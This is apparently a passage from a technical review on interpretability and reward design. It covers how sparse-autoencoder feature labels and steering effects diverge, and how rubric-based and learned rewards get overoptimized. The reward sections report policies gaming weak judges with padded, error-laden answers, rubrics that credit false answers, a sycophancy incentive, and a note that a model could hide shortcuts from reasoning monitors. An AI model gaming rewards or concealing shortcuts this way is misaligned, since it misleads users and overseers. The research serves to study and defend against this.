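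A feature's label can also be accurate at one strength and wrong at another. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied a feature in Qwen3 1.7B that was most active when the model disclaimed having thoughts or emotions. When they asked the model about its identity, 87.5% of its replies contained a disclaimer. Adding the feature lowered that rate to 34.4% at a moderate strength and to zero at twice that strength, although the label implied that the rate would stay high. At the moderate strength, the model wrote about contemplation and introspection instead.

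The moderate push also damaged the text, which weakens this evidence. Only 12 of 96 replies had normal variety in their wording, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. Standard checks for loops and very short outputs flagged none of the damaged replies, so other steering studies may have missed similar damage.

In Gemma 2 2B, subtracting a disclaimer feature lowered the share of replies with disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1% and switched every reply to a collective "we", while the text stayed fluent. The feature's label would lead a reader to expect fewer disclaimers, but not the new voice. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen wrote their labels from their own collection of replies, and a broader set of texts might have produced better ones. They screened 50 features in Qwen and found no further coherent switches, but Qwen's text broke down at the strengths where its style changed. Nobody knows yet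 how common the problem is.

### Features chosen by correlation

People looking for a feature that controls a behaviour often ignore the labels and pick features whose activity correlates with the behaviour. This correlation can misstate a feature's effect, as the politeness example shows. Within each class, replies with a high x tend to have a high y. If you regress the score, 0.6x + 0.8y, on x alone, the slope is 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.24, but adding 1 to x and leaving y unchanged raises the score by only 0.6. The remaining 0.64 comes from y. If the score were 0.6x − 0.8y, the slope would be −0.04, which has the wrong sign.

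Guo and colleagues measured this gap in four models, using one SAE at one layer of each. The tasks included naming capitals, completing antonyms and adding numbers, and the outcome was the log-probability of the correct answer. For each task, they picked the ten features whose decoder directions had the largest regression coefficients on one set of prompts. They then re-estimated the coefficients on other prompts and steered with the same features. They applied a small push, a quarter of a standard deviation of the feature's score, only at the last token of the prompt. The table covers 380 combinations of feature and task.

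| Model | Regression coefficient relative to steering effect (median) | Share with opposite signs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | about 130 times | 50% |
| Gemma 2 2B | about 270 times | 43% |
| Gemma 2 9B | about 400 times | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 300 times | 40% |

The difference in size is too large for noise to explain. Guo and colleagues ran 20,000 simulations in which the true coefficients equalled the true effects, and none produced a gap as large as the real one. The evidence that the signs differ is much less certain. Noise alone would produce opposite signs in almost half of the combinations, about as many as they found in GPT-2 and more than they found elsewhere. Of the 80 combinations where the coefficient and a gradient-based estimate of the effect were both clearly different from zero, 22 had opposite signs.

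The ratios also depend on how the features were picked, because choosing features for their large coefficients favours large ratios. When Guo and colleagues instead chose features with a statistical test of importance, the coefficients were typically 22 to 36 times the estimated effect, which is still a big gap but far below 400 times.

Part of the gap arises because the regression used only the feature's score at the last token, and many features are active only earlier in the prompt. For about a third of the features chosen by the importance test in GPT-2 and the Gemma models, the regression predicted no noticeable change from switching the feature off, but the gradient predicted one.

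Guo and colleagues recommend estimating the effect directly:

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(H)^\top \nabla F(H)\right]$$

H is the activation, Δ(H) is the planned change to it, and ∇F is the gradient of the output. For small pushes, the gradient's predictions matched the measured effects almost exactly, as expected. When the push equaled the feature's largest observed activation, the gradient still predicted the right sign in at least 93% of cases in every model, compared with 50% to 83% for the regression coefficients. At five times that size, the gradient's predictions were off by more than half for most features chosen by the importance test.

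### The dispute over steering

Running a concept's mean difference through the encoder to see which features become active doesn't work as a way to compare it with the direction of a feature for the same concept. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, showed why. They built a vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, in Gemma 2 2B. Its most active feature had a value of 95, but the same feature had a value of 89 when they put in a vector of zeros.

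The reason is that real activations share a large common component, and the encoder adds a bias to cancel it (about 86 for this feature). Subtracting one average from another already removes that component, but the encoder still adds the bias. A mean difference can also point away from a feature, which z can't represent because it can't be negative. Of the features that were active on either set of prompts, 51.2% were more active on the prompts without the behaviour. Mayne and colleagues suggest encoding the two sets of activations separately and subtracting afterwards. Until someone does that, a poor match between the averaged vector and the dictionary isn't evidence against either.

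Comparing how well SAE features and the mean difference steer is more informative. In AxBench, SAE features scored below the mean difference. Wu and colleagues took the concepts from the labels of SAE features and had a model write the training examples from those labels, so the benchmark tested each feature together with its label. A feature with a wrong label was at a disadvantage because the mean difference was still computed from examples of the labeled concept. This was so even though taking the concepts from SAE labels seems to favor SAEs.

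Arad and colleagues reran the SAE part of the test on Gemma 2 9B and removed features with low output scores.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, original result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, rerun without filtering | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features, rerun with output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Mean difference | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Vector trained to detect and to steer | 0.630 | 0.401 |
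| Written prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

They describe this as a two- to threefold improvement over the original result, but much of the gain was present before they filtered anything. Filtering multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31. They think the higher starting point could come from a different sample of instructions or an unstable judge model, and either would make it risky to compare their scores with the older ones.

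Filtering also removes concepts whose features have low output scores from the SAE average, but not from the mean-difference average. The remaining concepts may be easier for every method, so a fairer test would score the mean difference on the same concepts. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that SAE directions are useless for steering in general, since a test that takes little compute can find many that work.

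Jørgensen and Hansen changed the labels as well. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For each feature, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active and predicted the tag if that share passed a threshold. They scored the match between feature and tag as

$$F1^c = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + \kappa\,FP + FN}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0(1-\pi)}$$

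TP, FP and FN are the numbers of correct detections, false alarms and misses. π is the share of posts with the tag, and they set π₀ to 0.001. For a tag on 1% of posts, κ is about 10, so a false alarm counts about ten times as much as a miss. They kept tags with at least 50 posts and features that passed a low threshold on the output score, then took the 50 best matches. They chose a steering strength for each feature, whereas they say AxBench used one strength for all features.

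On several of the sites, steering with the features scored about as high as AxBench's reference score for LoRA, a method that trains small additions to the model's weights, but lower than prompting. The comparison with LoRA isn't quite direct, although the paper's subtitle says that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from AxBench, which used different concepts. Prompting also did better on the new topics than on the old labels, so LoRA and the mean difference might have improved too.

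Easier topics don't fully explain the result, though. The features nearly caught up with prompting on the part of the score that measures whether the concept appears in the text, even though both methods had to produce the same topics. The matching procedure also picked better features, which still steered better than random ones when Jørgensen and Hansen went back to the original labels. The output score added surprisingly little. This counts somewhat against the view that activity on inputs predicts almost nothing about steering, because most of the gain here seems to have come from carefully matching inputs to labels.

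Researchers also disagree about whether features that are easier to interpret steer better. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) calls the link unclear and notes that the usefulness of individual features varies widely. According to Jørgensen and Hansen, its results show some correlation, mostly in dictionaries with very few active features at a time. In their own test, the number of active features made little difference.

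### How crowding affects the strength

Choosing a strength for each feature matters partly because some decoder vectors have many close neighbours. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest push along each feature that raised a model's refusal rate by ten percentage points. They measured crowding as the average cosine similarity between a feature's decoder vector and its 50 nearest neighbours, which you can calculate without running the model. More crowded features generally needed a smaller push.

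This may be because a push along one feature also pushes along its neighbours. If two decoder vectors have a cosine of c, adding α times one also adds αc along the other. With a cosine of 0.5, a push of 4 along one feature is also a push of 2 along the other. Khan and colleagues had selected features related to refusal, so the neighbours may often have helped. For a feature whose neighbours do something else, crowding could just cause more side effects.

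The rank correlation between crowding and the required push was −0.546 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, −0.288 at the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, and about −0.2 in Llama 3.1 8B. The correlation disappeared at the deepest layer tested in the 2B model. In Qwen3 8B, crowding predicted whether a feature could raise refusals but not how large a push it needed. Even in the best case, crowding helps rank features but can't determine which strength to use. The study covered only refusals, and its keyword test caught just 57.5% of them.

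A benchmark that uses one strength for every feature will therefore tend to underrate isolated features, and it may push crowded ones so hard that the text becomes incoherent. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tested whether similar statistics predict how consistently a feature steers and how much it disturbs other features. They did, but crowding was the best predictor only in GPT-2 small, and other statistics did better in Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B. Anyone screening features this way will probably have to measure the side effects of some of them in their own model first.

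### Bad label, bad dictionary or more than one direction

The clearest evidence against a feature's label is a consistent effect that the label doesn't mention. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (Xie, 2025) looked for features that became active when a prompt asked Gemma 2 9B to write in lowercase. The two that stood out seemed to concern subjects such as audio and punctuation. Yet steering with either one, without the instruction, made over 91% of replies lowercase, compared with none before. The instruction itself produced lowercase in 80% of replies, and steering with the mean difference did so in 96%. The labels therefore failed to describe directions that worked well. The better results with Stack Exchange tags suggest that poor labels also considerably lowered SAEs' performance in AxBench.

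Xie's results for JSON look more like a problem with the dictionary than with its labels. Steering with three features whose labels related to JSON gave valid output 44%, 26% and 0% of the time, while steering with the mean difference gave it 98% of the time. Relabelling those three features wouldn't close the gap. But Xie tested only a few features, at a fixed strength, so another feature or a combination may work better. To blame the dictionary with confidence, someone would have to search all of it by effect, tune the strength of the best candidates, and still find nothing that matches the mean difference. On school mathematics problems, Xie got better results than the mean difference from a single feature whose strength decayed as the model wrote.

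A correlation across prompts doesn't measure the effect of pushing along a direction, whether or not that direction comes from a sparse dictionary. So a regression coefficient that is hundreds of times too large as an estimate of that effect isn't evidence against the feature's label or the dictionary.

Sometimes the problem may be the assumption that each concept has only one direction. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested three Qwen features labeled "philosophy-of-mind", "AI self-disclaimer" and "wonder/cosmos", whose decoder vectors were nearly at right angles to each other. Subtracting any one of them at moderate strength left recipes and repair instructions intact. When they subtracted all three together, some recipes kept their layout but had meaningless codes in place of content. A strict search found such codes in 7 of 72 replies. The same search found them in 6 of 2,400 replies with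 random directions that distorted the activations equally, and in none of 360 replies with five other sets of three features.

None of the three labels mentions recipes, so the features seem to share a role that testing them separately would miss. The evidence for a joint effect is still incomplete. When a single feature was pushed hard enough to cause the same distortion as the joint push, the codes appeared in 1 of 90 replies, and the uncertainty range for that result slightly overlaps the range for the joint one. In Llama, subtracting one feature did about as much damage as subtracting three when the pushes were equally large.

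A cleaner test would be to train the best single direction for one concept, then check whether two or three directions do better on new inputs with the same level of side effects. If they do, relabelling will not make a single feature enough for that concept.

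## Written criteria, learned reward models and policies trained on them

A wrong reward can do more damage than a wrong feature label, because training pushes a model towards whatever scores well, while a label misleads only the people who rely on it. Written criteria may differ from a reward model fitted to people's choices, and a policy that maximizes the score from either may produce answers that nobody wanted.

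### Two ways to score an answer

A rubric gives each criterion a weight, and a judge model decides whether an answer meets it. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine the judgments as

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

where g_k is 1 if the judge finds that criterion k holds and 0 otherwise. Faults have negative weights, so an answer earns points by avoiding them. Suppose a rubric for a medical question gives 5 points for naming the right diagnosis, 3 for advising an urgent scan and −2 for inventing a source. An answer that names the diagnosis, forgets the scan and invents nothing scores (5 + 2)/10, or 0.7.

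A reward model learns its scores from comparisons instead. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(y^+ \text{ beats } y^- \mid x) = s\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

Here r is the reward, x is the prompt and s is the logistic function. Training minimizes the average of −log P over the recorded choices, a loss similar to the preference losses for steering vectors. If two answers differ in reward by 1, the predicted probability that people pick the answer with the higher reward is 73%. If they differ by 2, it is 88%.

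Only differences in reward affect the predicted preferences, so adding the same number to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes nothing. These differences measure how often people prefer an answer, not how much better it is. If 95% of raters prefer the better-punctuated of two answers, the fitted difference is ln 19, or 2.9. If raters split 60 to 40 in favour of an answer with a life-saving warning, the difference is only 0.4. Someone writing a rubric would probably give the warning more weight than the punctuation. So a reward model can fit the recorded choices perfectly and still give scores that conflict with a sensible rubric.

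A reward model trained on a rubric's scores sometimes outperforms the rubric. In *LexReward*, Cai, Dai and colleagues (2026) used rubrics to score answers to Chinese legal questions, turned the scores into preference pairs and trained reward models on the pairs. The reward model for style identified the better-written text 81.75% of the time, compared with 79.00% for the rubric. The one for legal content scored 66.32 at choosing among several models' answers, compared with 60.27 for its rubric and 68.04 for an existing reward model. The researchers attribute the gains over the rubrics to ties: rubrics often give the same score to answers of different quality, while a reward model can separate them. Most of the gain in legal content came from two of the five tasks, where the rubric's choices had hardly beaten the average answer, as we would expect if ties were the problem.

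### The highest and lowest words

You can see what a reward model favours by searching for the answers it scores highest and lowest. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this exhaustively for one-token answers in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They took ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as a reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies had about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma.

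In the smallest model, the top token was "LOVE", with a score of 4.56, followed by words such as "felicity", "sonder", "wonder" and "HOPE". The bottom of the list contained "murderers", "rapist", "Hitler" and various slurs, with scores below −9. "Pathologist" and "blacks" were also there, both at −9.25, about the same as "killers" at −9.31. No sensible written standard of harmlessness would rate a mention of Black people about as harmful as a mention of killers. Christian and colleagues found a similar devaluation of several identity groups in longer texts, which they suggest may be an unintended result of training for harmlessness. If raters mostly see mentions of a group in hateful text, a reward model could learn to penalize the mention itself.

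The rankings differed starkly between models, even between models from the same developer. Some of those models had different base models, so the preference data may not be the only cause. Two reward models trained for similar purposes still can't be treated as interchangeable. One-word replies are also unlike most of the text that reward models are trained on, so strange scores for them may not reflect how the models score ordinary answers. Such scores matter more once a policy is trained to maximize reward, because that training can make its outputs unlike ordinary answers.

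### Rewards built from a constitution

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, combined descriptive criteria with optimized weights in a single reward. They used a model to turn Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into 329 separate criteria, then worked with the 89 most relevant to their experiments. Three open models each scored a set of candidate answers on these criteria and ranked the same answers using the constitution as a guide. The researchers then fitted weights to predict each model's rankings from its scores. The reward is the weighted sum of the scores.

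The constitution discourages sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear. But the sycophancy weight fitted to Gemma's rankings was positive, so a more sycophantic answer earned a higher reward. The weight was close to zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. An incentive toward sycophancy would have been hard to notice in an ordinary reward model, but here it was visible from the sign of one weight.

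Gemma may not have been rewarding sycophancy itself. With 89 overlapping criteria, the weight on one can reflect something the others measure badly, as the regression coefficients for sparse dictionary features did. Gaebler and colleagues tested a correction by increasing the penalty on sycophancy and training on the answers that then scored best. They asked each model to rate a text after the user said they liked it and again after the user said they disliked it. The difference between the ratings was substantially smaller after training in all three models. It also shrank for arguments, although the training used only poems and mathematical solutions.

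Changing a weight doesn't remove conflicts between goals. A higher weight on helpfulness made the models more helpful but also more harmful, because some requests were for harmful things. Changing the weight does let a developer choose a point on that trade-off without collecting new preferences.

The rubric also blocked a bias that the researchers planted by altering preference labels for a job-recommendation task to favour gender stereotypes. Policies trained with ordinary reward models picked up the bias and extended it to film recommendations, but policies trained with the rubric-based reward changed little. The relevant criterion measures whether a model treats people differently by gender, not which gender benefits, so its weight can't encode a preference for stereotypes. The same restriction would prevent the reward from capturing any good quality missing from the rubric.

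These experiments used fairly weak optimization. The researchers picked the highest-scoring answer from a fixed set of candidates and trained the policy to imitate it. They didn't let the policy search for new ways to score well, and the second gap appears during that kind of search.

### Selecting for a flawed score

Suppose each answer has a true quality Q and a proxy reward P = Q + E, where E is an independent error. Let Q and E both follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. The expected quality of an answer with proxy score p is then

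$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid P = p] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Q,P)}{\mathrm{Var}(P)}\,p = \frac{p}{2}$$

So an answer with a proxy score of 4 has an expected quality of 2 and an expected error of 2. Only about one answer in 430 scores that high. Choosing answers with higher scores still raises the expected quality, even though the gap between score and quality grows.

This changes if large errors are more common. In the table, the variance of the error is always 1, but the shape of its distribution varies. The Laplace distribution has somewhat heavier tails than the normal distribution, and the last distribution, a rescaled Student's t with three degrees of freedom, has much heavier tails.

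| Proxy score | Expected quality, normal error | Laplace error | Heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.24 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.41 | 1.34 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 1.41 | 0.42 |

With a normal error, an error of 10 is so unlikely that a score of 10 almost has to combine high quality with a large error. With a heavy-tailed error, a single huge error is the more likely explanation, and the answer's quality is probably close to average. Mild selection works slightly better with the heavy-tailed error than with the normal one, so testing only mild selection can be misleading about the effects of strong selection.

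Expected quality never falls below the starting average of 0 in this table. A policy can become worse than the untrained model only if what it does to raise its score also lowers its quality. Padding an answer with extra claims might do this, since each claim could earn a point but could also be wrong.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton (2022) gave the classic demonstration of overoptimization with language models. They optimized policies against learned reward models and found that a more trustworthy "gold" reward rose, peaked and then declined, as *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) recounts. Newer experiments find the same pattern with rubrics, which had seemed likely to resist overoptimization because explicit criteria should be harder to game.

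### When the judge misreads the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, on medical and science questions that each came with a rubric. For each subject, they trained one policy with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another with GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger judge. They compared both judges with a panel of three stronger models that took no part in training. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of criteria in medicine and 76% in science, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both.

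Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the judge had just started to credit and measured how many of those credits were wrong:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

N_k is 1 if the judge credits criterion k now but didn't at the previous check, and J_k is 1 if all three panel models reject that credit. This probably underestimates the judge's mistakes, since a credit doesn't count as a mistake if even one panel model accepts it.

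| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The rate can rise even if the policy stops finding new ways to exploit the judge. When real improvement slows, mistakes make up a larger share of the new credits even if the judge makes no more of them than before. The quality scores are more convincing evidence of divergence. In medicine with the weak judge, the panel's score for the policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36, while the judge's own score kept rising. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, the same policy rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 by step 350 and stayed close to that.

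So training with the weak judge did improve the answers, but it went on too long. Larger policies had the same problem. For policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate in medicine again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

The researchers used a model to sort, by cause, more than 53,000 cases in which a judge wrongly gave credit. In 36% of cases, the judge accepted part of a requirement, such as one of two facts. In 35%, it credited something the answer only implied or left unsupported. In 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic in place of the specific claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in almost the same proportions. A better judge therefore seems to make the same kinds of mistakes less often.

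A developer who can afford a panel at every check could stop when its score peaks. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, which needs no judge. They put the rubric C in the policy's prompt, collect its answers y, and compare how likely the policy finds those answers with and without the rubric:

$$\Delta = \text{average of } \frac{1}{|y|}\big[\log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y \mid x, C)\big]$$

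Δ is normally negative and moves towards zero as the policy learns to answer as if it had seen the rubric. In all four runs, Δ peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The weak judge's score was highest at or near the end of training, so it did not show when the panel's score began to fall.

The same experiment also compared putting the criteria in the prompt with training on them. With the medical rubric in its prompt, the untrained model scored 0.75 with the panel, about twice the highest score that training with the weak judge achieved without the rubric in the prompt. The comparison favors prompting, because a rubric often contains facts that a good answer needs. Still, the model could evidently follow most of the criteria when it had them, so a low score after training doesn't show that they were beyond its ability.

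### When the rubric leaves something out

Even a judge that applies a rubric correctly can't penalize a fault that the rubric doesn't mention. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this with the medical policy trained by the strong judge. When the panel models used the rubric to compare its answers with the untrained model's, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The table gives the average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

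| Quality | Untrained model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics help explain this. Criteria that reward an answer for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that penalize errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. Listing the facts that a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could mislead someone. During training, the answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. They met more of the criteria for included content (42.5%, up from 27.6%) and slightly fewer of those that penalize faults (49.6%, down from 51.6%).

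Longer answers also contained more false claims, but the share of claims that were false was almost uncorrelated with how well an answer met the criteria for included content (−0.008). The policy may therefore have made more mistakes mainly because it made more claims, not because a larger share of them were false. A link like this between score and error can push quality below its starting point.

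The judges without the rubric also had written criteria. Their instructions listed the qualities in the table, including conciseness and relevance, and required them to rate a short, accurate answer above a long list with several errors. Part of the result is therefore a disagreement between a description of a good answer that favours coverage and one that favours brevity. The drop in factual correctness is harder to dismiss, because a medical answer should be accurate whatever its length. No human raters compared the answers, and the researchers trained each policy only once.

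On HealthBench, whose rubrics gave 22.5% of the weight to avoiding faults, the same policy's overall rating fell by 0.24 points, compared with 1.02 on the original questions. The questions differed as well as the rubrics, so the comparison doesn't prove that the missing penalties caused the decline. A direct test would add those penalties to the training rubric and leave everything else unchanged.

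A misread rubric needs a different fix from an incomplete one. If a stronger judge applies the same rubric and withdraws the credit, the first judge misread it. If the stronger judge also gives the credit but independent raters still find the answer worse, the rubric probably left something out. Both problems can occur at once. With the stronger judge, the drop in overall quality shrank from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science, and the remaining drop is better evidence of missing criteria.

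### Credit for content that isn't there

Vague wording can make it hard to tell whether the judge or the rubric is at fault. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) describes a patient who asks how often to have check-ups after a stent operation and whether the schedule depends on the region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The answer only notes that guidelines vary by region, but the judge gives it credit. A criterion that said "considers the patient's location" would make this mistake even easier to make.

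To measure the problem, they took 1,000 answers that had earned credit in training and had another model delete everything that met the criterion, leaving only generic statements. GPT-4o-mini still credited 82.0% of the answers it had credited before, and GPT-5.4-mini still credited 69.8%. When the model instead deleted the generic statements and left the required content, the figures were 93.1% and 95.0%. Removing the required content therefore made surprisingly little difference, especially for GPT-4o-mini, the weaker judge. However, some of the original answers may never have contained that content, which would have left nothing to delete.

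A single wrongly awarded credit can reverse what the policy learns from an answer. Most of these studies use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose four answers score 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, for an average of 0.5. The first is 0.1 above average, so training makes it more likely. If 0.2 of its score was awarded for content it didn't contain, it should have scored 0.4, below the corrected average of 0.45, and training should have made it less likely.

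Fan and Yoon have the judge give three scores for each criterion: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. Only the lowest score counts. Their full method adds a reading test and revises the rubric during training. The full method raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, by 6.0 to 20.4 points over ordinary GRPO in three models. Removing the evidence checks lowered a 4-billion-parameter model's score by 1.2 points on the hardest part of HealthBench and by 2.6 points on a dental benchmark.

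Better rubric wording alone doesn't explain the gains. The same small model, retrained from the start with the final, revised rubric, scored 9.0 on the hard HealthBench questions, compared with 13.0 for the full method and 10.6 for ordinary GRPO with the original rubric. Each model was trained only once, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

Penalties could miss their target in a similar way. If a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to a model's written reasoning, the model could avoid some of the penalty by taking shortcuts without mentioning them there.

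### Rubrics that reward the wrong answer

A rubric can also state something false. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ImpossibleRubrics*, had eleven models write rubrics for questions that the supplied evidence couldn't answer. One question required a single probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, although the evidence included no trials of preventing infection. A model-written rubric gave full marks for "0.0%", as if the lack of trials proved that the drug doesn't work. The judge applied the rubric faithfully, giving 100 out of 100 to an answer of 0.0% and 36 to an honest answer that no estimate was possible, so a better judge wouldn't have helped.

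The researchers had a strong model read each rubric and write an answer meant to exploit it. They counted the rubric as exploited if this answer went beyond the evidence but scored at least as high as an honest one. Across 150 questions, 8% to 26% of rubrics were exploited, depending on which model had written them. On 45 especially difficult questions, the rate was 36% to 98%. Rubrics based on a careful statement of what the evidence allowed were never exploited on these questions. Telling the rubric writer to reward faithful use of the evidence lowered the rate for all three models tested, to between 22% and 49%.

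The exploitation rate depends heavily on which model judges whether an answer goes beyond the evidence. For the same 45 rubrics and answers, it was 33.3% with one model and 75.6% with another. The test is also harsher than training in one respect, because the attacking model can read the rubric, whereas a policy in training has to find the rubric's weaknesses from the scores.

Flawed rubrics can still be useful. Even the weakest writer's rubrics withstood the attack on about three-quarters of the 150 questions. Picking the best of a few answers is also mild selection, which can raise quality even when the score has large errors, as in the heavy-tailed example. Hundreds of training steps against the same rubric would select much more strongly for answers that exploit its flaws.

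### Dropping criteria at random

A policy can learn a trick, such as opening every answer with a tidy summary, because the same criterion rewards it at every step. Yang and colleagues try to prevent this by ignoring a random part of the rubric at each training step. With m_k equal to 1 for the criteria they keep and 0 for the rest, the reward is

$$\tilde R = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k g_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$$

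All the answers to one prompt have to face the same criteria in a given step, or comparing their scores would make no sense.

On average, dropping criteria changes only the scale of an answer's advantage over the rest of its group, and GRPO removes that scale. But dropping criteria also adds noise, and it adds more to a lead that rests on one criterion than to an equal lead spread over several. Suppose one answer leads by 4 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, both leads average 2 points. The first has a standard deviation of 2, since the lead is either 4 or 0, and the second has a standard deviation of 1. The researchers suspect that this noise slows the learning of tricks that depend on one criterion, but they present this as intuition, not an established mechanism.

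They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used a stronger model to score the answers on separate benchmarks. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter model's medical score peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers kept rising. The table gives the stronger model's scores, with the late scores averaged over steps 400 to 600.

| 8-billion-parameter model | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
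|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% dropped | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropping about half the criteria raised the late score by 2.0 points in medicine (before rounding) and 7.0 points in science. The peaks hardly changed, so dropout mostly slowed the decline. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak in science would have given 67.5, about ten points more than the late score with dropout. Dropout is therefore most useful when it is unclear when to stop training.

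Dropping more criteria doesn't always help. In medicine, dropping about 60% of them gave a score 0.5 points below the full rubric's, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what makes an answer good. For the smallest model, dropping half the criteria didn't improve the late medical score. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated a group's answers lowered the late score from 28.2 with the unaltered rubric to 27.0. The extra weight may have fallen on criteria that the policy was already learning to game.

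Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout because when one is dropped, another can keep rewarding the same trick. If three criteria measure the same thing and each has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only 12.5% of the time. Dropping similar criteria as a block raises this to 50%, and doing so further improved the late scores in both subjects and at every model size.

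### Telling the best answers apart

Another remedy is to make the score more accurate where the policy will end up. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, with strength β. The best policy then multiplies the original probability of each answer by

$$e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

so small differences in reward near the top have a large effect. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, use this to argue that overoptimization comes mainly from errors among the best answers. Let an answer's quality be its rank among the original model's answers, from 0 to 1, and set β to 0.1. A perfect reward gives an average quality of 0.90. If the reward reverses the order of the bottom half, the average is still 0.90. If it reverses the order of the top half, the average falls to 0.60.

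In practice, a rubric often can't separate two very good answers. Zhang and colleagues had a model write a first rubric from the prompt alone, then showed it the two highest-scoring answers and asked for criteria to tell them apart. For one patient with serious symptoms, the new criterion was that the answer should call for urgent imaging. Repeating this with more pairs focuses the rubric on differences that matter among strong answers.

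| Rubric for health questions | Win rate after training |
|---|---|
| Prompt only | 21.7% |
| One pair of good answers | 22.4% |
| One pair of excellent answers | 26.5% |
| Four pairs of excellent answers | 31.4% |
| Four pairs of excellent, diverse answers | 34.4% |

The win rate is against a stronger version of the same 8-billion-parameter model. When both answers were strong, agreement with the judge on which was better rose from 40.3% with the first rubric to 49.2% with four excellent pairs and 47.9% with the diverse ones. Ties count as wrong, so 40.3% isn't worse than guessing. For weaker answers, agreement rose only from 66.2% to between 68.9% and 69.8%.

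This fits the theory, but accuracy at the top can't fully explain the result, because the diverse pairs gave a higher win rate with slightly lower accuracy. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates, which may have favoured policies that matched its preferences. HealthBench is a partial check, and scores there rose from 0.300 to 0.351. In longer training runs, the refined rubrics delayed overoptimization, but the scores still declined eventually.
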